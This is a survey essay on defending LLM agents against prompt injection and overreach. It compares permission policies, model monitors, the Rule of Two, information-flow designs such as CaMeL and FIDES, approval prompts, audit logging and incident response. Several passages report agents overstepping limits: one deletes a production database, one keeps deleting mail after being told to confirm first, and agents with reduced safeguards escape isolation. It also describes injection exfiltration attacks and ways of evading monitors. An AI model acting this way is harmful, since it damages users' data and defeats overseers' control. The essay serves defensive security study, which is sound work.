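Some of the errors they describe would be easy to miss. The model might turn permission for "the assigned nurse" into permission for every nurse, or drop a condition such as "for their team". It might also omit an explicit prohibition and rely on a default refusal, which another rule can override. The longer procedure raised the share of prohibitions translated correctly from 37.5% to 87.5%. Those percentages match three and seven successes out of eight, so the sample may have been very small. The statements were also general access rules, which usually specify permissions more fully than an agent's task does.

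Training seems to correct the form of a policy more readily than its meaning. *RAISE* (2026) trained small models to write policies in Cedar, another language for access rules. After the first stage of training nearly every policy was valid, but many still granted the wrong access. To detect this, the researchers test each policy against two bounds:

$$A_{\text{required}} \subseteq A_{\text{policy}} \subseteq A_{\text{permitted}}$$

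The policy must allow every action the task requires (the lower bound) and no action outside those permitted (the upper bound). For the manager's request, the lower bound would include reading today's invoices, and the upper bound would exclude sending mail to outsiders. Checking the policy against these bounds catches serious errors if someone supplies the right bounds.

*ActGov* (2026) also restricts the model to proposing policies. A solver searches for any case in which a proposed policy would violate a fixed set of security conditions, and the system deploys the policy only if no such case exists. If the firm had specified that bank correspondence never goes to an outside address, that condition would hold however badly the model wrote the other rules. The proof covers only the specified conditions and does not show that the policy matches the user's request.

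Meng and colleagues give the model the easier job of selecting from policies that developers have already written and filling in values such as the $50 limit. The best models did this with more than 94% accuracy. The model reads only the user's request and the policy descriptions, and the user confirms the selection. If a request does not make clear which site to use, the agent gets no access. The remaining errors matter because an attacker can exploit a policy that happens to be too broad. But they are less dangerous than the same error rate in a model that reads hostile pages, because the attacker cannot keep rewriting a web page until the model selects such a policy.

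### Models used as the check

A model can also judge individual actions, including in tasks that no rule anticipated. In Chrome, a separate model called the User Alignment Critic decides whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. Parker explains that the critic receives only a description of the action and no unfiltered web content, so a hostile page cannot influence it directly. The page can still influence it indirectly, because the model that proposed the action has read the page. An attacker might get that model to propose a payment that looks like a normal part of the task. Neither Parker nor Berschadski reports how often the critic is wrong. Chrome enforces its site limits with fixed code but relies partly on a model to choose them, because a variant of the critic checks whether a new site is relevant to the task.

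When the monitor is a model, the firm has no precise specification of what the check will allow, so engineers can test it on examples but cannot prove it correct. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites evidence that attackers can get past both an agent and the model guarding it by optimising a separate attack on each. *ToolGuardian* reports encouraging results with an open model that received structured facts about a tool, explicit guidance and a fixed format for its answer, but still concludes that models are less convincing when they have sole authority.

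OpenAI likewise separates enforced controls from advisory ones and advises against relying only on advisory controls for effects that must never happen automatically. A firm can follow this advice by executing an action only if both the fixed rules and the model allow it. The model can then stop a suspicious message to a known supplier, which the address-book rule would permit, but it cannot approve a message that the rules forbid. The model may still block legitimate work by mistake.

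### Robust models and outside enforcement

People who would rather invest in robust models can point out that attack success rates are falling and that monitors take engineering work, slow the agent down and block some legitimate tasks. Training can also reduce overreach that no attacker caused. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model to use only the authority a task needs. In a follow-up study of 400 tasks, this reduced the rate of actions with excess authority by 6.99 percentage points. They regard such training as an addition to permission checks and sandboxes, not a replacement for them.

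*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that a model used as the only boundary has to interpret ambiguous instructions, and that hostile input can change what it does. The second point is convincing, but the first is weaker because whoever writes the policy has to interpret the same instructions. The paper accepts that this problem remains open. For an action that a rule can describe, such as sending mail outside the firm, enforcement outside the model gives a guarantee that training does not. But fixed rules may not catch a false account number in an otherwise normal invoice, and the model's judgement may then be the only automatic check left.

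Another objection is that sufficiently capable agents will find a way out of any confinement. In July 2026, OpenAI agents running with reduced safeguards in internal evaluations escaped their isolation and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper argues that the security principles had not been applied across the whole boundary, so the incident does not show that confinement cannot work. This is fair, but the same argument could be made after any escape. Better evidence that confinement works would be a boundary that engineers had analysed beforehand and that then held against capable agents.

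Explicit rules have an advantage over retraining regardless of how this dispute is resolved. If an administrator removes an action from the permitted set and changes nothing else, everything the old policy blocked stays blocked. Retraining a model does not guarantee this, because a new version that resists one attack may be vulnerable to another that failed against the old version.

How much a firm can trust confinement therefore depends heavily on the agent. The mail assistant's policy covers five tools, and people could read and test its monitor thoroughly. For a coding agent with a shell, the boundary includes a whole operating system and its network services. Anderson's requirement that people be able to test the mechanism completely is about as hard to meet there as it was for GCOS III.

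## Keeping hostile content from steering privileged actions

The mail assistant's monitor applies the same rules to a call whether or not the assistant has just read a stranger's invoice. Other controls depend on what the agent has read. The coarsest forbid certain combinations of abilities, and the most detailed label every piece of data and track it through the task.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

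Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three abilities that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out

Untrusted content delivers the attacker's instruction, private data gives him something to steal, and an outside channel carries it to him. If any one of these is missing, the theft fails. Willison counts loading an image or showing the user a link as outside communication, so few agents lack such a channel. He mainly warns people who connect tools to an agent themselves, since no vendor checks the combination. A single tool can also provide all three elements, as with a GitHub connector that could read issues filed by strangers, open private repositories and publish what it found in a pull request.

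Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

The main difference is in C. An agent that reads strangers' mail and can delete the firm's files, but cannot send anything out, falls outside the trifecta because it cannot steal data, yet it has all three properties under Meta's rule. Meta also allows an agent to have all three if a person, or some other reliable check, supervises it. An agent can also change which two properties it has during a session. For example, it could browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens the firm's internal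 systems.

The office manager's assistant has all three properties. If it read mail only from trusted senders, it would miss invoices from new suppliers. Without access to her private data, it could not work on her mailbox. The most practical choice is to restrict sending, so that the assistant sends messages only to trusted recipients or saves them as drafts until she has checked them.

An agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. With A and C, it can post spam wherever it can write. With B and C, it can delete the wrong files by mistake, or obey a message an attacker sent from a colleague's compromised mailbox. With A and B, it can give the manager a false due date. Meta accepts most of this. It lists spam, agent mistakes, excessive privileges and misinformation in the agent's answers among the problems the rule does not solve, and describes the rule as a supplement to least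 privilege.

A more serious problem is that the properties are hard to count. Cline's triage agent read strangers' issues and ran commands but held no publishing credentials, so a developer might have counted only A and C. However, the agent shared a cache with the release job, which gave it a path to the credentials. Counting by session can also mislead, because an agent may save an attacker's text to memory in one session and read it in the next. The rule is therefore a quick way to find designs that need more protection, but an agent that passes may still be unsafe.

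### Privileges that fall as the agent reads

The Rule of Two mostly sets an agent's abilities in advance. David C instead recommends limiting them during the task to the privileges of whoever wrote the text the model is processing.

Kenneth Biba devised a similar policy in the 1970s. His model gives each program and each piece of data an integrity level, which expresses how far the system trusts it. Under the low-water-mark version, a program may read anything, but each time it reads, its own level falls to that of the data if the data's level is lower:

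$$i_{\text{program}} \leftarrow \min(i_{\text{program}},\, i_{\text{data}})$$

The program may change only data at or below its current level. If it has read a stranger's file, it can no longer alter a system file, whatever the stranger's file contained.

Suppose the manager's own data has level 2, mail from known suppliers has level 1 and mail from strangers has level 0. The assistant starts at level 2, drops to 1 when it opens an invoice from Hartley, a regular supplier, and drops to 0 when it opens a message from a stranger. It can then no longer change her calendar or her mail settings. But Biba's policy would still let it read the rest of her mailbox, because the policy limits only what a program changes. It could also send the bank correspondence to a stranger, because the stranger's mailbox has level 0. To prevent the theft, the system must either require a high level for sending or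 add a separate rule for secrets.

David C's rule is stricter because it also removes the assistant's access to the rest of the mailbox. After opening one invoice, the assistant could tell the manager its due date, but it could not compare the account number with earlier ones, put the date in her calendar or answer the supplier. She would have to start a new session for every message. Software could start those sessions for her and pass only limited results between them. Designs that separate reading from acting work in roughly this way.

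### Separating the plan from the reading

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that untrusted text a model has read must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can give reliable security guarantees, so they describe narrower designs that can.

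In one design, the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any outside text. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss, the plan has two steps: read the calendar, then send an email to the boss's address. A stranger's calendar invitation cannot add a step or change the address, though it can change the email's contents.

A fixed list of tools protects less when the tools are flexible and the plan leaves their arguments open. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits to using only the commands for finding and moving files. An injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

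Another design gives each document to a separate model with no tools. For the manager's list of due dates, the harness could start one such model per message and accept only a validly formatted date. The doctored invoice could then result in a false due date for itself, but it could not affect the other invoices or make the agent send a message.

The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, generalises this. A privileged model plans the task and calls tools but never sees untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. A conventional program called the orchestrator stores the quarantined model's output in a variable and gives the privileged model only the variable's name. The privileged model can propose to send `$VAR` to the accountant, and the orchestrator substitutes the text when it makes the call.

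For a mail assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect these restrictions to reduce the assistant's usefulness only slightly in most cases, because the choice and order of actions should rarely depend on what a stranger wrote. The plan does need some flexibility. For example, if the user asks the assistant to tell regular collaborators about a holiday, it must first identify them, so it cannot know in advance how many messages to send or to whom.

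### CaMeL, from request to policy check

CaMeL, a 2025 design from researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, provides this flexibility by writing the plan as a computer program, which can contain loops and conditions. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) welcomed the design after what he considered two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress".

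Suppose the manager asks, "Send the due date on Hartley's latest invoice to our accountant." CaMeL would handle the request in four steps.

1. The privileged model receives her request and the descriptions of the tools, but no mail. It writes a program in a restricted version of the programming language Python. In simplified form:

```
mail = get_latest_mail(sender="Hartley")
due  = quarantined_model("Find the due date", mail)
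send_mail(to="accountant", body=due)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It fetches the message and records that the value `mail` came from an outside sender.
3. The quarantined model reads the message and returns some text. The interpreter stores this as `due` and records that it derives from the message.
4. Before the interpreter sends anything, it compares the recorded origins with a policy. The recipient came from the manager's request and the body from Hartley's message. If the policy permits that combination, the interpreter sends the mail. If not, it can block the call or, as TechSpot describes, ask the user to confirm.

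If Hartley's message is the doctored invoice, the quarantined model may well follow the instructions in small type, but it can only return text. The program contains no search for bank details, and the recipient is already fixed. At worst, the accountant receives a strange message instead of a date. If the manager had asked the assistant to write to the address printed on the invoice, the recipient would also come from outside text, so the policy could stop the call.

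The privileged model writes the program before any tool has run, so it must be given the format of each tool's output. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, had to add this information to every tool description in its tests, as did the original CaMeL evaluation. The paper describes this as a modest, one-time job. That seems right for a developer with a fixed set of tools, but not for someone who adds new tools every week. Willison similarly thinks that developers can use CaMeL and the other design patterns, but that people who mix their own tools cannot.

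More fundamentally, CaMeL's plan cannot depend on what the tools return. If the manager says "do the tasks on my to-do list", the privileged model cannot write the program, because the steps are in a list that it is not allowed to read.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) write that such defenses reduce the number of tasks completed on AgentDojo by up to 30%, citing the 2025 preprints on CaMeL and on FIDES, a related design from Microsoft. They argue that such comparisons are partly unfair because the protected agent has to finish without breaking a policy or asking anybody, while the unprotected agent may do anything, as though a person had approved every step.

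In return, few attacks succeed. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL and a rule-based defence called DRIFT with several models on AgentDojo's tasks. Most attack success rates for the two defences were below 3%. The two sets of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence succeeded 50.4% and 34.7% of the time.

### Labels and how they spread

CaMeL's record of where each value came from is a form of information-flow control. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out the rules for FIDES in more detail. Every piece of data has two labels. The integrity label records whether an untrusted party could have written the data, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it. The labels allow two kinds of policy:

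- An action with consequences may go ahead only if the decision to take it, along with any argument that matters, rests on trusted data.
- A message may go out only if everyone who will receive it is allowed to read its contents.

Forwarding the bank correspondence violates both policies, because an invoice prompted the action and the stranger isn't authorized to read the letters. Each policy is also useful on its own. With only the confidentiality policy, an injection could still trigger a message, but not one that revealed anything to someone not entitled to it. The manager could still send a confidential letter to a new lawyer if only the integrity policy applied, because the decision would be hers.

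When a program computes a value from several inputs, the result must carry labels at least as restrictive as those of all the inputs. The operation that combines labels is called a join, written ⊔:

$$\ell_{\text{output}} = \ell_1 \sqcup \ell_2 \sqcup \ell_3$$

For integrity, the output is untrusted if any input is. For confidentiality, only people who may read every input may read the output. Suppose the assistant's model has three texts in its context window when it writes a one-line message giving the due date of Hartley's invoice:

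| Text | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| Hartley's invoice | Untrusted | Manager, accountant, Hartley |
| A letter from the bank | Trusted | Manager, bank |
| The model's message | Untrusted | Manager |

Under these labels, the assistant may not send the date to Hartley or the accountant, even though Hartley supplied it and the accountant may read Hartley's invoice. The system cannot safely relax this restriction, because the model computes its output from the whole context window and nobody can yet show which parts affected the result. If the system ignored the bank letter's label, an injection could make the model write an account balance instead of the date, and the system would let the assistant send it. If it ignored the invoice's label, it would treat an instruction in the invoice as though the manager had given it.

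Labels also accumulate, because the message stays in the context window and everything the model writes afterwards inherits its restrictions. Each new document can add restrictions but not remove them. If one document in ten is untrusted, the context has only about a 12% chance of still being trusted after the agent has read 20. Researchers call this label creep or label explosion.

Costa and colleagues compared three GPT-4o agents on AgentDojo: an ordinary agent without label checks, the same agent with the checks, and FIDES with the checks. The table gives the share of ordinary tasks each completed when there was no attack.

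| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The checks stopped every attack that broke a policy. Without them, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent, excluding cases that the benchmark misjudged. The attacks were a standard set from AgentDojo rather than adaptive ones, but that matters less than it would for a detector, because the checks depend on a text's source, not its wording.

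The ordinary agent with checks failed so often because one untrusted document restricted everything that followed. FIDES delays this by storing a tool's result in a variable whenever reading it would make the context's labels more restrictive. The planning model receives the trusted parts of the result, such as a date generated by the mail system, with variable names in place of the rest. It can query a quarantined model about a variable or, if necessary, open the variable, which triggers the restrictions. Hiding the text does not replace the checks. With them switched off, 21 injections succeeded against FIDES, because nothing prevented the model from opening a hostile variable and continuing to act.

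FIDES did worse than the ordinary agent on travel tasks. The policies there let many tools run in an untrusted context, so the checks did not hurt the ordinary agent, while GPT-4o often had trouble with the variables FIDES uses. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Some of the remaining failures are intentional, because several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

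Dividing the work among several agents keeps some contexts free of restrictive labels. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this without a language model. They generated random tasks of 20 tool calls, divided each task among five agents, marked some calls as sensitive and counted how many calls ended up with a sensitive label.

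Labels spread less when the agents could pass data to each other directly. With four sensitive calls, routing everything through a central agent raised the share of labelled calls about 5 percentage points above the ideal arrangement. Adding more agents also reduced the spread, but the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents helped as well. Even the ideal arrangement did not stop the spread. The simulation counts labelled calls, not failed tasks, so it does not show how much work a firm would lose.

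A more precise remedy would be to identify which inputs influenced an output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests estimating how much information each input contributed, removing inputs to see whether the action changes, or studying the model's internal workings. Costa and colleagues mention an existing method that identifies which messages mattered and regenerates the answer from those alone. In the example, the model would write the date again without the bank letter in its context, and the assistant could then send the date to the accountant.

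### Authorised exceptions

Until such methods are reliable, a useful system needs a way to relax labels deliberately. Declassification releases specified sensitive data to people its label would exclude. For example, the manager could declassify the due date so that the accountant can see it. Endorsement lets the system treat specified untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. The manager could endorse Hartley's invoice so that the assistant can act on it.

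FIDES can make some exceptions automatically, based on how much information an answer can carry. Suppose the manager asks the assistant to check her latest three emails and create a calendar entry if one of them requests a meeting. The planning model has the quarantined model answer yes or no, and may read the answer because a single yes or no cannot contain an instruction or an address. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into another variable, which the assistant passes to the calendar without reading it.

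An attacker who writes one of the emails can still determine the answer, so the exception is safe only if both outcomes are acceptable. The same applies to longer lists of options. Costa and colleagues suggest letting the quarantined model choose among scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply and forwarding an email. An attacker could choose forwarding, which would be harmless only if other rules fixed the recipient and the message. Repeated questions give the attacker more control, since ten yes-or-no answers allow 1,024 combinations.

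Other exceptions need a person's approval. Kolluri and colleagues, some of whom also worked on FIDES, built a successor called PRUDENTIA that is designed to ask for approval less often. It gives the planning model the labels and policies that apply, so the model can look for a permitted route instead of running into a refusal. Before the model opens a variable, it must explain why and list the calls it plans to make next. It can also ask the user to endorse the data. If an email contains a to-do list of ten items, for example, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals.

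The researchers compared four designs on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini model. The approvals in the table are totals over all the tasks each agent completed.

| Design | Approvals needed | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, approval for every action with consequences | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | About 17 | 59.1% |

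With another model, o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES 36.8, while the share of tasks completed with approvals allowed was slightly lower, at 73.2% instead of 75.7%. By this measure, label checks save work for a firm that would otherwise require approval for every important action. For a firm that lets its agents run unsupervised, they would only reduce the number of tasks completed. The researchers ran these tests without attacks and assumed that the user would approve every call in a successful task, so the figures measure how often the system interrupts the user, not how well the user decides.

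On WASP, a benchmark for browser agents, PRUDENTIA blocked every attack and needed no approvals. The attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the website. The test was favourable because the user only wanted to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never had to base a decision on what a stranger had written.

Kolluri and colleagues left declassification out of PRUDENTIA because whether it is right to release private information depends heavily on the situation. They prefer to ask the user about each message. Endorsement has a similar weakness, since all ten actions on the to-do list then depend on a single check of the email. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that a digital signature could sometimes support an exception, for example for a payment service's documentation, but notes that a signature shows who wrote a text,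 not whether it is safe or correct.

### False data inside a permitted plan

Even with a fixed plan and correct labels, an attacker has some influence over the contents of a permitted action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that drafts a reply to an attacker's email. A quarantined model writes the draft, and an injection can make it copy private details from its input into the draft as invisible characters. The draft could also carry a new injection to a colleague's assistant. The confidentiality policy can keep private details from people who aren't allowed to read them, but it does not stop false statements or new injections sent to people who are.

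The text that the user sees is equally exposed to hostile content. Costa and colleagues describe an email that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. The manager would then miss an overdue notice even though nothing had violated a policy. Requiring summaries to use only trusted text would prevent this, but would also stop the assistant from summarising her incoming mail.

FIDES normally checks only tool calls and treats answers to the user as harmless. That is unsafe in a product that loads images in its answers, because loading an image can send data out, as it did in EchoLeak. Costa and colleagues account for this by letting developers apply the policy to answers too.

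Information can also leak through the agent's choices. Suppose the assistant opens one public web page if the mailbox contains an overdraft notice and a different one if it doesn't. Neither address contains private text, but whoever runs the pages can see which one the assistant opened and infer whether the notice is there. FIDES tracks the data that the agent copies, but not what an observer can infer from its sequence of actions. A stricter rule would have to forbid almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read something secret, and Costa and colleagues decided that this would be too restrictive.

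An integrity label also doesn't guarantee that the agent's decision is a good one. In one banking test, the user asked the agent to change the account password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent saw a large amount, decided it was suspicious, and changed the password without reading the untrusted description of the payment. This broke no policy, because amounts and dates counted as trusted data.

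The altered account number remains the hardest case for the mail assistant. A policy that checks only who decided to make the payment would let it through, because the manager did ask for it. A policy that also requires the account number to come from the firm's own supplier records would stop it, but would also block the first payment to any new supplier, because the records don't yet contain that supplier's number.

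## Human approval, logging and incident response

A rule that blocks every first payment to a new supplier is too strict for most firms. The harness can instead pause the assistant and ask the manager. She may know something the rules don't cover, such as that she ordered the goods last week. If an injection caused the payment request, she has a chance to refuse it.

The harness has to enforce the pause for human approval, because the model can fail to follow an instruction to wait. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and it did not stop when she told it to.

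### Why approval prompts weaken

According to the security company BeyondTrust, coding agents requested about 1.28 million commands in four weeks, while people made about 132,000 requests. Approving every command would have meant about ten approval prompts for each human request. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* cites these figures in an Arabic summary of an article sponsored by BeyondTrust.

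NIST's August 2026 post compares an agent's frequent approval requests with attacks on login confirmations, in which an attacker with a stolen password repeatedly sends confirmation prompts to the victim's phone until the victim accepts one. NIST warns that users of an agent that asks too often learn to click "allow" just to keep the work moving. The flood of prompts in a login attack is a warning sign, but an agent's prompts come from ordinary work, so the user may already have the habit when the first malicious request arrives.

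Many users stop answering approval prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the actions ran with automatic approval, which some users choose to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. Approving `python3 setup.py`, for example, runs whatever code the script contains. Such reports cannot show how often people approve harmful requests, since few people report the times a prompt led them to refuse one.

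Some tools let a user extend one approval to the rest of the session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving, rather than growing trust. A product that widens an agent's permissions because its user keeps clicking "allow" could therefore be giving the agent more access only because the user is tired.

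An approval prompt can also mislead a careful reader if the model wrote it. After reading the doctored invoice, the assistant might ask, "Send the payment details needed for today's invoices?" when the call forwards a year of bank correspondence to a stranger. The harness should build the prompt from the call and execute only the call that the manager saw. NIST adds that agents can ask users for missing information during a task, and that attackers could use this feature to obtain passwords. The Model Context Protocol's documentation warns against using this feature to request sensitive information.

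Even an accurate description of the next step is sometimes not enough for a user to judge whether to approve it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right. The user can see the problem only by connecting the attachment with the earlier copying step and her original restriction.

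Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 volunteers. Each used one of four approval screens and judged 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
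| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Rearranging the facts may have helped too, but with 20 people per screen the difference could be due to chance. When the harm depended on a link across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either of the last two screens. The test probably makes all four screens look more effective than they would be in practice, because half the requests were harmful, which gave people reason to stay alert.

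Yan studied 113 people outside the software industry who supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. In seven of these, the agent went beyond what the user had asked without any attacker prompting it, for example by buying travel insurance or reading private messages. One group had to approve each action themselves. For the second group, a model approved routine actions and referred the rest to the user. The third group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action.

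When the agent asked for approval, the three groups approved 40.3%, 46.1% and 66.8% of the excess actions. The last figure is partly a selection effect, because people who had chosen "never" saw no prompt. But the third group also blocked the fewest excess actions overall, about 40% compared with 60% and 54%. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until the agent made a specific and often reasonable-sounding request.

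These error rates come from people who had just started. Eighteen prompts in about 11 minutes are too few to measure fatigue, and neither study followed anyone through a working day.

### Plans, irreversible actions and outside text

The user can instead approve a plan before the work starts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* describes a research system, ACE, that replaces step-by-step prompts with one decision on an abstract plan. Devin prompts the user to approve its plan and, later, the finished code change. NIST mentions similar "flight plans" as a way to reduce fatigue.

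Plan approval protects the user only if the agent writes the plan before it reads any outside text and the monitor then holds it to that plan. The plan also has to be specific, because one like "deal with supplier mail" would allow the agent to do almost anything.

Another option is to sort actions by how much harm they could do and whether they can be undone. In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), fixed rules first refuse dangerous actions, then allow low-risk ones, and a person decides only what remains. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* shows the danger of leaving out the human decision. It reports that an agent at the software company PocketOS ran into mismatched credentials in May and deleted a production database and its backups. No attacker was involved, and the chief executive said the agent had blanket permission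 to run deletion commands without confirmation.

The harness could also request approval only for actions prompted by outside text. This requires fine-grained tracking like that in CaMeL and FIDES. With coarser tracking, nearly everything a mail assistant does after opening its first message would require approval.

Suppose the manager gives her assistant 12 tasks in a day, and it takes 200 actions: 170 searches, reads and visits to approved websites, 14 reversible changes such as calendar entries, 15 sent messages and one permanent deletion. Outside text prompted eight of the 30 changes, messages and deletions. Three actions matter:

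- Because of the doctored invoice, the assistant tries to forward the bank correspondence to a stranger.
- While tidying a folder, it tries to delete old tax records permanently, although its plan was to archive them.
- It attaches a full spreadsheet to a message for the accountant, although the manager had asked it to send only the totals.

| When the harness asks | Prompts | Which of the three reach the manager |
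|---|---|---|
| Before every action | 200 | All three, among 197 others |
| For each task's plan, and for departures from it | 14 | The forwarding and the deletion |
| Before irreversible actions | 16 | All three |
| Before changes, messages and deletions prompted by outside text | 8 | The forwarding |
| In either of the last two cases | 21 | All three |

At the median times in Hossain and colleagues' study, 200 prompts would take the manager 54 minutes with short descriptions and nearly two hours with the best screen. Sixteen prompts on the best screen would take about nine minutes. The plan allows a message with an attachment to the accountant, so it would not catch the spreadsheet unless the monitor also tracked what went into the file. The rule about outside text would not catch either of the assistant's own mistakes.

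Asking the manager about irreversible actions looks best here, but she may approve a harmful one. If she approved harmful requests at the lowest rate in the study, 24.2%, and judged each independently, she would have a 56% chance of approving at least one of the three. The firm should therefore use fixed rules wherever it can and save prompts for cases that need judgement. The address-book rule described earlier would block the forwarding without asking her. In a separate test by Hossain and colleagues, a monitor that tracked where each file's contents came from reduced how often one agent did harm in malicious runs from 43.3% to 5.0%, with no human input. With the monitor, the agent completed 100 of 120 harmless runs, down from 104.

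*Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a user denies a request, so the monitor has to apply the same limits to the next attempt.

### Records that show what happened

If the forwarding succeeds, the mail server's log can identify the assistant as the sender but does not show why the message was sent. Enterprise Security Tech, reporting on joint government guidance, describes the same problem with agents that approve payments or alter contracts while their actions look legitimate in audit logs.

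An investigator has to combine several records. OpenAI's guide gives a minimum list that includes who started the task, the agent, the relevant context, the action and its destination, any approval or refusal, and the result. For the forwarded mail, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | The manager, 9:14, "List the invoices that came in today and say when each is due" |
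| Agent | Mail assistant, with the versions of its model, harness and policy |
| Content read | Identifiers and fingerprints of 12 messages, including the doctored invoice |
| Action | The exact call to send mail, with its recipient and attachments |
| Decision | The rule that allowed it, or the approval screen the manager saw and her answer |
| Result | The mail server's message number and time of acceptance |

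A conventional log is most likely to lack the content field. With that field, an investigator can see that a request for due dates led to a message to an address found in a supplier's invoice. But logging everything an assistant reads would duplicate the manager's mailbox, which creates a privacy problem. OpenAI recommends keeping references and decision records, and minimising the content. References are enough for mail that stays on the server, but a stranger can change a web page after the attack, so the firm needs its own copy of outside pages.

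The harness or monitor should write these records to a system that the agent has no permission to change. Otherwise an attacker who can run commands through an injection can also delete the evidence. According to Lebanon24, NIST, the NSA and CISA published practices in October 2026 that include keeping tamper-resistant logs, using trusted timestamps and recording actions the system refused. Recording refused actions is useful because a blocked attempt to forward mail may be the first sign that an invoice containing hostile instructions is circulating.

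Surapani and colleagues want every important action to be traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They conclude that few documented deployments reliably meet all three requirements from end to end.

Asking the assistant why it forwarded the mail is no substitute for logs. The assistant generates its answer from a context window that contains the attacker's text, and that text can include an instruction not to mention it, as the EchoLeak email did. Even without an attacker, a plausible explanation may not describe the computation that produced the tool call. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop recommended capturing more of the model's reasoning as it works. This record can suggest where to look, and the attacker has had no chance to influence it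 through a later conversation. But it is still the model's output, so investigators should check it against the tool calls and the server logs.

### Stopping, cleaning up and reversing

The first job is to stop the assistant and revoke its credentials. OpenAI points out that these are separate operations. Ending a task may leave a valid token with another service, and revoking a token does not stop work already under way. ExecutiveGov reports from the workshop that disconnecting one computer may not be enough either, because an agent can act through several connected services. A firm also cannot always revoke a key itself. Lebanon24 describes a leak of outside providers' keys from OpenCode's hosted service, where some users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. Only the provider that issued such a key can cancel it, usually at the request of an account holder who may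 not know about the leak.

How much an organisation has to shut down during an incident depends on its records. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that an organisation that cannot establish the extent of an incident may suspend far more than it needs to, and proposes observability and containment as criteria for judging systems in advance. OpenAI would automate only well-bounded containment steps that people have approved beforehand, and leave ambiguous cases to human responders. But participants in the NIST workshop feared that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react.

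Responders should copy the context window, the saved memory and the agent's settings before anyone cleans up, because deleting a poisoned note, for example, would destroy evidence.

Clearing the memory is harder than deleting one sentence, because the assistant may have summarised the attacker's instruction in its own words or saved it in several places. OpenAI lists memory poisoning among the attacks to test for, but does not describe a clean-up procedure. If each note records when and in which session the assistant wrote it, the firm can remove every note written after the invoice entered the context, along with later notes based on those. Without such records, it is safer to restore a copy from before the first exposure, even though some useful notes will be lost. The assistant should not decide which notes to keep, because the poisoned memory may influence its choice.

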